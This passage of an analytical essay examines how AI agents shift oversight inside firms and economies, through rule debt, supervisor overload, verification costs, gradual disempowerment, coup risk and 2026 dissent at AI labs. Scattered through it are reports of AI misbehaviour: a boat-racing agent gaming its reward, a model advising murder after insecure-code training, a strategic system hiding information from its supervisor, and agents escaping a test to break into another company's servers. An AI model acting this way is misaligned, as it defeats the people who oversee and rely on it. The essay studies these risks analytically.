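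The boundary can also move without any change in what agents can do. Certification, insurance and new professional rules could make responsibility easier to transfer. Hydari and Muzaffar point to automated investment advice, which operated under the existing rules for advisers while American regulators issued guidance clarifying what they expected of it. They predict that execution will usually move out before final commitments do, and that failures could bring responsibility back. So the claim that responsibility limits replacement "however capable the agents" is right about capability, but it assumes institutions will still want a person to be responsible.

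Hydari and Muzaffar say their examples illustrate the theory but do not test it. They suggest measuring verification cost by the expert time a check requires, and transferability by the warranties and liability limits in contracts. Such data could show whether companies draw their boundaries where the theory predicts.

### Rules that move into prompts

Hydari and Muzaffar call the hidden burden in the last proposition "rule debt". It builds up when a company's decision rules move out of its formal systems and into prompts that nobody manages. The name comes from technical debt, the later work that programmers create when they take shortcuts. A prompt that tells an agent when to escalate a claim or approve an exception is in effect company policy, but it may have no owner, version history or tests.

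Suppose an insurer requires a person to review every claim above $5,000, and a claims manager copies this rule into her agent's prompt. A year later the insurer lowers the limit to $3,000 and updates its official claims system. The manager has changed jobs, and nobody remembers to update the prompt. The agent keeps paying $4,000 claims without review, and the insurer is still responsible for every payment.

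A company can update every agent at once only while the agents share a single set of instructions. If 300 employees have each written their own instructions, the company first has to find them all, then work out which ones contradict its policy. Hydari and Muzaffar recommend a register of agent instructions that gives each rule an owner, a history and a test record. They also expect some companies to return to integrated providers after discovering how much of this work those providers used to do.

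Rule debt is not quite as new as the theory implies. Offices have always run partly on habits that no formal system recorded, and a prompt is at least written down. But a clerk who follows an outdated rule may hear about the change from a colleague, and someone can ask her why she followed it. An agent can keep applying the old rule to every claim until someone looks for it.

### Responsibility without control

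A company with rule debt is responsible for decisions whose rules it no longer knows. Hydari and Muzaffar describe how responsibility and information can also be split between companies. Suppose a firm that sells an AI audit tool lets a general-purpose agent deal with its clients. The agent collects the request, chooses which evidence to send, presents the conclusion and records the client's approval. The audit firm still takes the blame if the conclusion is wrong, but another company now holds much of the record it would need to defend itself.

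The firm keeps what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority but loses some of its real authority, because someone else decides what it gets to see. This can happen without a contract that transfers responsibility. Hydari and Muzaffar propose letting the agent submit a case, ask about its progress and collect the signed result, while the firm gathers the evidence and runs the review itself.

The same separation can occur inside one company. If an agent selects the documents, writes the summary and recommends a decision, the manager who signs is as responsible as before but may know only what the agent has shown her. Hydari and Muzaffar define the accountability boundary as the place where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off are all found, but their examples show that these can be separated. The view that responsibility protects human control depends on their staying together.

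### AI as normal technology

Hydari and Muzaffar explain why particular kinds of work stay under someone's control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument about the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They expect its effects to be large but slow to arrive, because organizations change much more slowly than software.

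Narayanan (2026) put the timescale at a couple of decades in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference. Companies have to connect agents to old systems and give them knowledge that professionals have never written down, and regulators have to decide what to allow. Reliability is another obstacle. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent succeeds on the same 70% of tasks every time, a company can give it just those tasks, but if it has a 30% chance of failing on any task, someone has to watch all of them.

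Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more time directing and controlling agents as the agents take over execution. Their follow-up essay, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), compares the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the lifting. They divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering a result that someone can answer for. They argue that AI has greatly reduced the work of execution, but that people still need to understand a system to decide what it should do and to take responsibility for it.

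The best evidence for this view is a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code, but only 30% more software releases. This fits the idea that human decisions and checks are slowing releases, although some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. The number of releases also doesn't show whether anyone understood what was in them.

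The employment figures also give the view some support. Federal Reserve economists found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than they estimated it would have without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say the effect comes more from slower hiring than from dismissals. An AI-first hiring rule also acts on hiring, so a lack of AI-related layoffs would not show that the rule has little effect.

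### How the argument has held up in 2026

In July, Narayanan said the framework would hold unless there was a discontinuity, such as AI systems that build ever better successors. Even then, he argued, no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work, because most of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. He also thought that AI was much better at tasks with checkable answers than at creative ones, and that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great feats of scientific invention. He said his explanations for this were hypotheses that needed testing.

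Recent mathematical results are hard to reconcile with the claim that machines are far from great feats of invention. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different, a central conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation. Anthropic had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis shortly before. Proofs do have checkable answers, so these results still fit Narayanan's view of where AI does best.

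Earlier that month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the effects on society. They also want serious reform of existing institutions, which they value as a source of stability. As evidence that agents could not yet do open-ended research, they cited a test in which expert reviewers rejected the papers frontier agents had written.

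In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) objects to people who respond to each advance by naming something AI has not done yet. This is a fair complaint about arguments that rely on what agents cannot do, and the rejected papers may turn out to be another example. It is weaker against the argument from responsibility, which would still apply if agents could do everything. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) observed after the November results that human researchers still set the agenda and were responsible for making sense of what the machines produced.

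The blogger theahura (2026) makes a more direct challenge in *AI is not a normal technology*, writing that they have yet to hear why AI could not do anything a person can, "including manage other AIs". If supervision is only a skill, agents can probably learn it. But even an agent that supervises perfectly has no license to lose and no money of its own to compensate a client, so a company would need some other reason to think the agent could be held responsible for the work.

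Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why people will keep this role. The first is that today's agents are too unreliable for a company to release important software that nobody has properly tested and understood. This reason will weaken as agents improve. The second is that "we don't have to cede control to AI", even if the technical barriers disappear, because society can keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. This reason could last much longer, but it concerns what people can choose, not whether companies will choose it when their rivals do not.

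### When only the signature is left

Narayanan himself warns that people could lose control while keeping their jobs. He advises against using agents as black boxes because he thinks it would lead people to give up control gradually. He also avoids handing agents tasks he has not yet mastered, because he would lose what little skill he had and depend on them more. Someone who used agents in both ways could approve work for years without being able to say what was wrong with it.

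Narayanan and Kapoor think badly supervised agents are still the exception. They argue that cases in which an agent deletes a company's database get attention because such carelessness is unusual. But a deleted database is also easy to notice, while a manager who approves a plausible report without reading it attracts no attention unless the report turns out to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nobody has good data on how common poor supervision is in high-stakes work, and call this one of the most critical gaps.

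Approval rates alone would not show whether a reviewer is checking an agent's work. A reviewer who approves 98% of it may have an excellent agent, or she may have stopped reading. A company could tell the difference by planting 50 known errors in work that awaits her signature. Finding 45 would show that her review catches most errors, while finding only five would show that her signature no longer represents much checking. Repeating the test every year would show whether her judgment was fading as she relied more on the agent.

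The company could also ask her to explain some past decisions without the agent's help, including what evidence would have changed her mind. It could try to find out who owned the rule behind each decision in a random sample, and when anyone last tested that rule. It could compare the time she spends on a review with the time an independent expert needs to do it properly. A shorter review might only mean she has better tools, so the comparison is most useful alongside the planted errors.

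Staffing records would test the stronger claim that responsibility keeps people employed. If it is right, companies that sign off more work should need more people qualified to do it, and should turn work away when they cannot find them. The audit partner who goes from signing 20 opinions a year to 200 would be evidence against the claim even if she still caught every planted error, because the firm would have kept control with far fewer people. If she caught hardly any, the firm would have lost control as well, even though she still signed every opinion.

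## The view that checking cannot keep pace with output

An audit partner may sign more opinions than she has time to check, even if she is doing her best and nobody decided that she should stop checking. Some economists think oversight will usually fail in this way. Managers want to keep control and pay people to exercise it, but agents produce work faster than people can check it.

### Instructions with gaps

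A company would need much less checking if it could write down what it wanted in every case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why it can't by comparing an AI system's goal to an incomplete contract. Developers often express the goal as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. They cannot foresee every situation, so the score sometimes departs from what they wanted. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race.

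Most of the reasons economists give for gaps in contracts also apply to reward functions. People don't think of everything, and working out more terms costs money, whether lawyers or engineers do it. Contracts also leave out things a court could not verify, much as reward functions leave out things nobody yet knows how to make a system learn. Sometimes the parties leave a question open on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore describe faulty rewards as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The same reasons apply to the written instructions companies give their agents.

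Human workers' contracts have gaps too, but people are good at filling them. In one example, a woman earns a fee for each box she carries across a room, and a vase of water stands in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she expects that if she broke it she might have to pay, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the term "implied terms" for such unwritten obligations, which come from law and custom. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

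A general rule against disturbing things would not solve the problem. The boxes might hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, in which case nobody would mind if the vase broke. Or those patients might hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. A person decides what to do by predicting what the people around her would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to learn to do this too, and that it is different from learning one user's preferences.

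The vase example is dated, because today's agents have learned from a vast amount of human writing and most would go around the vase. The remaining gaps are harder to spot. An agent may not know, for example, that a particular company never chases a recently bereaved customer for payment. Knowing a norm also doesn't guarantee acting on it. *An Economy of AI Agents*, which Hadfield co-wrote, cites an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code. After this training, the model advised a user who was having trouble with a spouse to hire an assassin. It had not done so before the training, and it presumably still knew that murder is wrong.

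Someone therefore has to check what agents do in the cases their instructions left open. Nobody has a list of those cases, so the checker cannot review only them.

### What the company measures

Companies often try to reduce checking by measuring results and rewarding good ones. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how this can backfire when a job has several parts and only some are easy to measure. Teachers paid according to test scores may work harder on what the tests cover and spend less time encouraging curiosity. A flat salary could be better for students, even though it gives teachers no financial reason to work harder.

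Their formal version concerns a homeowner who hires a building contractor. She can measure whether he finishes on time, but she can't measure his courtesy or attention to detail. For a flat fee, he is willing to work a certain number of hours and divide them as she asks. If she adds a bonus for speed, every hour he spends on detail costs him part of the bonus, so he spends all his hours on speed. If a job done without attention to detail is worthless to her, her best contract has no bonus.

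This result is extreme because the model assumes that an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. If doing one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measurable one can help both. Still, some evidence fits the general idea. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on whether electronics firms employed their own salespeople or used independent representatives. Difficulty in measuring each person's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own. Employees usually have weaker financial incentives than contractors, so they have less reason to neglect work that nobody measures.

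AI developers often do what this theory warns against, since they train agents by strongly rewarding success on tasks they can score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a self-driving car. A developer can fairly easily reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will find it hard to reward the car for helping traffic flow by accommodating other drivers. The developer might get a better car by weakening the reward for arriving quickly.

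The analogy with the contractor is imperfect. He neglects the details because his hours are limited, and more time would probably improve his work. A company can always run an agent for longer, but training reinforces whatever raises the score, including neglect or damage that the score doesn't measure. More training can therefore make this problem worse.

People who check agents are in much the same position as the contractor. A support manager may have a quota of 40 customer cases a week and also have to review what an agent told other customers. Her company can count the cases but cannot measure how carefully she reads. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that companies should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, which suggests separating the two jobs. The company would then employ someone on a flat salary just to review the agent's work. Under an AI-first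 hiring rule, however, a manager could fill that post only by showing that AI cannot do it.

### One supervisor and fifty agents

A company that did create the post might still end up with a reviewer who approves most work unread. Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority shows how. A supervisor has probability E of understanding a decision well enough to judge it, in which case she chooses what is best for her. An agent has probability e of working out a proposal. If she doesn't understand the decision and the agent has a proposal, she approves it. The agent's real authority, the probability that it effectively makes the decision, is therefore (1 − E)e.

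The probability that the agent's proposal is also the best for the supervisor is a. If a good decision earns 1 unit and any other earns nothing, her expected gain per decision is E + (1 − E)ea.

In a hypothetical case, a supervisor's agents are capable (e = 0.95) and usually want what she wants (a = 0.9). Each agent faces one decision a day, and she has time to understand four decisions a day in total. She can therefore understand 80% of the decisions with 5 agents (E = 0.8), but only 8% with 50 agents (E = 0.08).

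| | 5 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she understands a decision (E) | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Each agent's real authority | 0.19 | 0.874 |
| Expected gain per decision | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Expected gain per day | 4.9 | 43.3 |

With 50 agents, the gain per decision falls by about a tenth, but the total daily gain rises almost ninefold. Although the supervisor works as hard as before and can still overrule any agent, the agents effectively make 87% of the decisions, up from 19%.

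In the calculation so far, a bad decision earns nothing, and Aghion and Tirole's basic model also leaves out proposals that lose the supervisor money. If bad actions cause losses, supervising more agents becomes less attractive. The supervisor approves about 0.1 bad proposals a day with 5 agents and about 4.4 with 50. Moving from 5 agents to 50 therefore adds 38.5 units of gain and 4.3 bad actions. The move is worthwhile for the owner unless a bad action loses more than about nine times what a good one earns.

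This threshold is a/(1 − a), which is 9 when a is 0.9, and it does not depend on the number of agents. Above it, the supervisor should reject everything she hasn't read, and the extra 45 agents would add nothing. If a rises to 0.99, the threshold rises to 99, so an owner with better-behaved agents can reasonably accept the risk of much larger losses. But an owner who believes a is 0.99 when it is 0.9 will accept risks she should refuse.

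She can guard against this mistake by choosing at random which decisions to read. After 100 days she would have read 400 of them, enough to tell whether about 1% or 10% were bad. She would not need to read more if the company doubled its number of agents, because the accuracy of a random sample depends mostly on its size. This is a good answer to the claim that checking has to grow in step with output, but it works less well for rare disasters. A sample of 400 would most likely miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions, even one that could bankrupt the company. Sampling also requires a supervisor who can recognize a bad decision.

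As agents improve, the supervisor also has less reason to read any particular decision. In the model, understanding a decision raises her expected gain by 1 − ea, where e is the probability that the agent has a proposal. This increase is 0.55 units when e is 0.5, but only 0.145 when e is 0.95. A sensible supervisor with other work to do would therefore read less.

Aghion and Tirole give a further reason for companies to overload their supervisors. People put more effort into a proposal when their supervisor is unlikely to overrule it, and an overloaded supervisor can rarely do so. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best number of subordinates is therefore always higher than it would be if effort were fixed. The supervisor could instead promise to work less, but the promise would not be credible.

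Today's agents probably don't become discouraged when someone overrules them, so this reason may not apply to them. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a more strategic system would have to consider what its supervisor knows. If she would overrule it once she understood enough, it would have a reason to withhold information from her. They ask whether people could have information about a system's performance that the system would ignore.

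Aghion and Tirole note that the supervisor in their model would choose an infinite number of subordinates if there were no wages or other fixed cost for each one. AI agents usually cost much less than employees, so this limit is weaker for them. Urgency has a similar effect to a wide span of control, because a supervisor who has little time before a product becomes obsolete will investigate less and approve sooner.

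### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The same imbalance could arise across a whole economy. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of having an agent do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. They model the cost to automate as the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so doubling the computing power halves the cost.

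In this model, the cost to verify a result is wt/S, where w is the expert's wage, t is how long it takes to find out whether the result is good, and S is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment can take years to become apparent. The waiting counts as a cost even when nobody is working, because whoever approved the investment remains responsible for it. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often tell early how something will turn out. But experience takes years to build, and computing power grows much faster.

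A company uses an agent when the agent costs less than a person's wage, and it checks the result when checking costs less than the company is willing to pay. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. The table uses invented numbers for an economy with 100 tasks, before and after a large fall in the cost of computing.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Tasks before | Tasks after |
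|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 30 | 48 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 10 | 42 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 20 | 2 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 40 | 8 |

Agents can cheaply do 40 of the tasks before the change and 90 after it, while people can afford to verify 50 throughout. Catalini and colleagues call the first number minus the second the measurability gap, and it rises from −10 tasks to 40. The verifiable share, taken here as the proportion of agents' tasks that people can afford to verify, falls from 75% to 53%.

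Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be misleading. Ten tasks were already in the runaway risk zone when the gap was negative, because agents could not yet do some of the work that people could verify. The number of tasks in that zone is a better measure of the danger.

The table also shows that the amount of verified work can grow while the verifiable share falls. That amount would shrink only if checking became more expensive. Catalini and colleagues expect this because people who no longer do routine work gain less experience. They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which each correction an expert makes becomes training data for a system that may later take over her work.

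Expert wages could add to the problem. If an expert checks work twice as fast as a colleague but charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more. In the basic model, which takes wages as given, experience makes checking cheaper, but in an extension where wages rise faster than experience, it makes checking more expensive. Catalini and colleagues derive these results from assumed cost curves rather than from measurements of what companies spend on checking.

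### The hollow economy

Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to go ahead with work they can't afford to verify, rather than leave it undone, because someone else will bear much of the harm. If a check costs $10 and prevents an expected $40 of harm, it is worth doing overall. But if only $8 of that harm would fall on the company, the company saves money by skipping the check.

Catalini and colleagues call the resulting bad work "counterfeit utility" because it looks like good work at first. An agent might write software that passes every test but contains a security flaw. A tutoring system might keep students happy by giving them the answers, and an investment fund might earn steady returns by taking a small risk of an enormous loss.

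They calculate the amount of counterfeit work as (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the total work that agents do, s is the share that people verify, and τ measures how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 units of work, s at 0.6 and τ at 0.95, there are 20 units of counterfeit work. If total work grows tenfold to 10,000 units while s falls to 0.5 and τ to 0.9, counterfeit work grows 25-fold to 500 units.

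τ falls because of another assumption, that alignment needs constant upkeep. In the model, if people stop overseeing agents while the measurability gap is positive, τ decays exponentially. An AI model with fixed parameters won't drift just because nobody is watching. But its supplier may replace it, and the company's customers and policies will change, so an agent can still end up further from what the company wants.

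Catalini and colleagues warn of a "hollow economy" if counterfeit work grows faster than productivity. Measured output would be very high, but a growing share of it would be useless to people, and hidden faults would accumulate until many of them caused failures at once. One precursor they cite is Zillow Offers, a home-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm systematically overvalued houses. But Zillow's losses appeared in its own accounts, which gave it a strong reason to stop. For a hollow economy to develop, losses would have to take much longer to appear or fall on somebody else.

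Narayanan and Kapoor also think human checking is a bottleneck, but they expect companies to wait for it. The GitHub study they cite, in which the amount of code grew far more than the number of releases, looks more like waiting than reckless deployment. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely used AI products produced work that people could check in seconds, such as chat answers and short pieces of code. So far, the effort of checking does seem to have held companies back. Software may be an unusually favorable case, though, because many of its faults appear quickly and embarrass the company that released it.

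### Letting AI do the checking

If human time is the bottleneck, other agents could check the work. Catalini and colleagues include this option in their model, where a company can choose whichever is cheaper, a human check or an AI check, and the cost of the AI check falls as computing power grows. In theory, this closes the measurability gap.

They reply that the agent and its checker may share the same blind spots, especially if they learned from similar data. If an agent makes 5 errors in every 100 reports, an independent reviewer who misses a tenth of them leaves an average of 0.5, while a reviewer that shares most of the agent's blind spots and misses four-fifths leaves 4. In both cases, the company can truthfully say that it reviewed every report. Catalini and colleagues model the problem as a penalty that makes alignment decay much faster when AI does the checking. They assume that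 this penalty is large, so their model cannot be used to determine how serious the problem is.

The reply is least convincing where a check doesn't rely on a similar model's judgment. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use AI to find mathematical proofs, because they can check a proof without knowing how the system found it. A program that checks proofs line by line won't share a language model's blind spots. Agents can also usefully check one another, as the coordinating agents did in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

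The penalty also compares AI checks with human checks, which is often the wrong comparison. If people can't check most of this work, the alternative to an AI check is no check at all. A reviewer that catches only a fifth of the errors is an improvement, as long as the company knows how little it catches. The danger is that the company becomes overconfident and releases more work. If it used to release 100 reports with 5 errors, and an AI reviewer halves the error rate, it might release 1,000 reports with 25 errors. That could be a good trade if the errors are easy to fix, but a terrible one if any of them could kill someone.

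Human reviewers are not fully independent of the agents either, because the quality of the agents affects how carefully people check their work. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2020 model by Athey and colleagues in which workers put less effort into learning about a decision when an AI system usually makes it. An organization may then do better to leave the decision with a person, or even to avoid making the AI more reliable.

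Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes an automatic test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution rather than verification. Human verification then covers only the checks that nobody has automated, so a new automatic test can never show that human verification has stopped being the bottleneck. It is more useful to ask how much harm could come from the work that still needs a human check. Catalini and colleagues expect the boundary between execution and verification to keep moving as measurement improves, so automatic checks could still spread faster than the work that needs them.

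### Ways to make checking keep up

Catalini and colleagues propose several ways to expand verification. Better monitoring tools could summarize an agent's behavior for experts to read quickly. Cryptographic records could prove which model did the work and what data it used, although a perfect record of how an agent reached a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion right. Simulated practice could give people experience they no longer get from routine work, but Catalini and colleagues accept that agents can already do any task that people know how to simulate perfectly.

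Liability and insurance would change what companies are willing to pay for checking. In the earlier example, a company that had to bear all $40 of the expected harm would pay $10 for the check. Catalini and colleagues expect that companies selling agents would then compete on their ability to insure the results. They also want developers to build agents that become more cautious when human oversight weakens, which would make unverified work less dangerous.

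Agents could also help by telling people which decisions to check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might show how well aligned it is, since a badly aligned system loses more when it is overruled. But they warn against just counting requests, because a strategic system could ask only about decisions where it already agrees with its supervisor. A company would have to compare the decisions the agent asked about with a random sample of those it didn't.

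The most direct remedy is to limit how much work agents do. A company can calculate the most agent work it should allow by dividing the amount of counterfeit work it can tolerate by (1 − τ)(1 − s). In the earlier example, with τ at 0.9 and s at 0.5, a company willing to tolerate 20 units could run only 400 units of agent work instead of 10,000. If it verified 90% of the work, it could run 2,000. It would first need a reasonable estimate of τ, which it could get only by checking some of the work it had planned to leave unchecked. Until it found a cheaper way to verify, it would have to turn down orders that a less careful competitor could accept.

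## The view that competition removes human control by small steps

If companies that refuse work they cannot check keep losing it to less careful rivals, they will shrink or start copying those rivals, and people will lose control without anyone trying to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that similar pressures act on governments and culture, and that together these pressures could leave humanity permanently unable to influence its future. Most other accounts of AI catastrophe involve AI systems seizing power suddenly, but this one requires only that they be cheaper or better than people at one job after another.

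The argument starts with why institutions serve people. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need their work. A government that depends on soldiers and taxpayers has to keep them reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate, whether or not it cares about them. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this second kind of influence because every society has always had it. In a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that civilization serves people well mostly because of this influence. He expects institutions to serve them less well once human thinking "ceases to be useful".

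### Wages and spending

Pay for work accounts for about 60% of American economic output, and consumer spending for about 70%. The two figures overlap because people spend their wages. Workers earn money by making what other people want, and their spending shows companies what to make next. If AI does the work, less money reaches workers, so companies have less reason to make what workers want. Earlier machines did not have this effect because they took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it may also do the jobs people would have moved to.

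They name several incentives that push companies in this direction. Agents are easy to copy, and most of the minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes that come with employing people don't apply to them. Companies that hand decisions to AI may also decide faster and better, so that rivals with strict human oversight can't keep up. The argument depends most on this last incentive, but it is a prediction, and it fails wherever oversight prevents losses larger than its cost or customers will pay extra for oversight.

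Another incentive, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, can operate before agents are good at the work. A company that expects AI to take over a job in five years has little reason to train people for it, and students have little reason to learn it. By then, few people may be able to do the job, and the company would need the agents even if they turn out worse than expected. An AI-first hiring rule could have this effect just by discouraging people from choosing certain careers.

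Healthy wages in the meantime would not disprove the theory. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before it is complete. They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose that people's total income doubles from 100 to 200 while the economy grows from 100 to 2,000. People are disempowered in relative terms because, although they are twice as rich, they now direct a tenth of all spending instead of all of it. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy until everything people need costs three times as much, the disempowerment becomes absolute, because their 200 buys only what 67 used to buy. The example doesn't specify who owns the other 1,800, a question the theory's critics discuss at length.

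### How governments and culture could follow

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters could not be relied on to step in before this point, because governments would be losing their reasons to listen to them. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens' work, and one with automated police and soldiers need not worry that they will refuse an order. The precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can ignore its population. It is an imperfect precedent, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive a change in the government's source of income, at least when officials and soldiers are still people.

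The argument about culture is similar. Beliefs that ruin the people who hold them have tended to die out with their communities, which has limited how harmful a successful belief could be. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a belief can survive without healthy human followers.

Losses of human control in one area can then cause losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Remedies may also just move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, that makes up for lost wages, but people then rely on a government that needs them less than before.

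This is a good reason not to rely on any single remedy, but it does not show that the losses will spread. Kulveit and colleagues describe the links between institutions as "agnostic to human values", and voters who still have power can use the same links to regulate companies. Their prediction therefore depends on the claim that companies, governments and culture will all have reasons to use fewer people at about the same time.

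### The path inside one company

Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies, but the same process can occur in a single office. Suppose an insurer employs 12 people who each handle 100 claims a week. Two leave. Their manager cannot show that AI is unable to do the work, so the posts stay empty and agents take over the 200 weekly claims. The agents do well, and soon they draft a decision on every claim for a person to approve. More people leave until four remain. A second agent now reviews the drafts and passes only the doubtful ones to the staff. The claims director follows the work through a weekly summary that a third agent writes.

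Then she discovers that the agents have been refusing a kind of claim she thinks the company should pay. She has the right to switch them off. But her four remaining employees could handle at most 400 of the 1,200 weekly claims, and none has decided a claim without a draft in two years. So she asks the agents to suggest a solution.

She has the same formal authority as she did at the start, but using it would now cause more disruption. Switching off the agents after the first two departures would have left 200 claims a week with no one to handle them, and now it would leave 800. Nobody made an obviously foolish decision along the way, and she could easily have reversed each step at the time.

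| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Posts stay empty | Shopify makes managers show that AI cannot do the job, and American software employment has grown more slowly than economists expected without AI | Documented |
| Agents draft | About half of Shopify's code submissions come automatically from chat conversations | Documented |
| Agents review | Coordinating agents limited errors in experiments, but there are no good figures on how often companies let an agent's approval be final | Partly documented |
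| Managers rely on summaries | Models of overloaded supervisors predict it, and Lütke complains of staff who pass on AI work unread | Mostly conjecture |
| Authority becomes unusable | Follows from the earlier steps if nobody interrupts them | Conjecture |

It is also conjecture that each step leads to the next. A company may leave posts empty and let agents write drafts for years without letting agents approve them. The insurer could have kept a few people who handle claims unaided, so that it could always return to handling claims without agents. But that team would have cost money every year to guard against something that had not happened yet, and a rival without one could have charged less.

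Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much AI systems spend without supervision. The insurer might get the most use from a simpler figure, the number of claims it could still handle next week if the agents stopped. At the end of the story that number is at most 400 out of 1,200, and the director learned this only when she needed all 1,200 handled.

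### Employees who can refuse

Any of the eight people who left the claims office could have refused to reject a valid claim, or told a regulator that valid claims were being rejected, and their departure removed that check. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what happens when this kind of resistance disappears at the top of a government or an AI company. Even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the state, and these people can refuse orders, resign or reveal what is happening. A leader whose AI workforce did the same jobs and obeyed every order would no longer need their consent.

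Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI systems that surpass the best human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the people most likely to attempt such a coup are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects. A shop that uses agents for customer service doesn't pose this risk, but the same mechanism also works on a small scale. A finance director who wants to hide a loss needs an accountant to cooperate, whereas an agent might make the false entry without objecting. A developer could train the agent to refuse, in which case the company's honesty would depend partly on its software supplier.

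Recent events at the companies that build the most advanced agents show that staff can act as a check, but a fragile one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said that the safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, not that it was fake, and that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

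Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and it doesn't measure gradual disempowerment. Coxon's account of why people carry on is more relevant, because it is testimony from inside two companies that competition works as Kulveit and colleagues describe. But those companies are in an unusually intense race, and an insurer's managers probably feel much less pressure.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The Straits Times' *They're playing with our lives* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also removed an earlier pledge to stop developing its models if it could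 not control their risks.

A month later, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both sides. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

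The public evidence does not show who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the company owned the dangerous agents and could dismiss the employees who told outsiders about them. OpenAI had also denied an August report that it had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. A spokesperson told The Next Web that research leaders in the relevant areas all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

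Dissent continued after the firings. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought AI's power was dangerously outpacing human control. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

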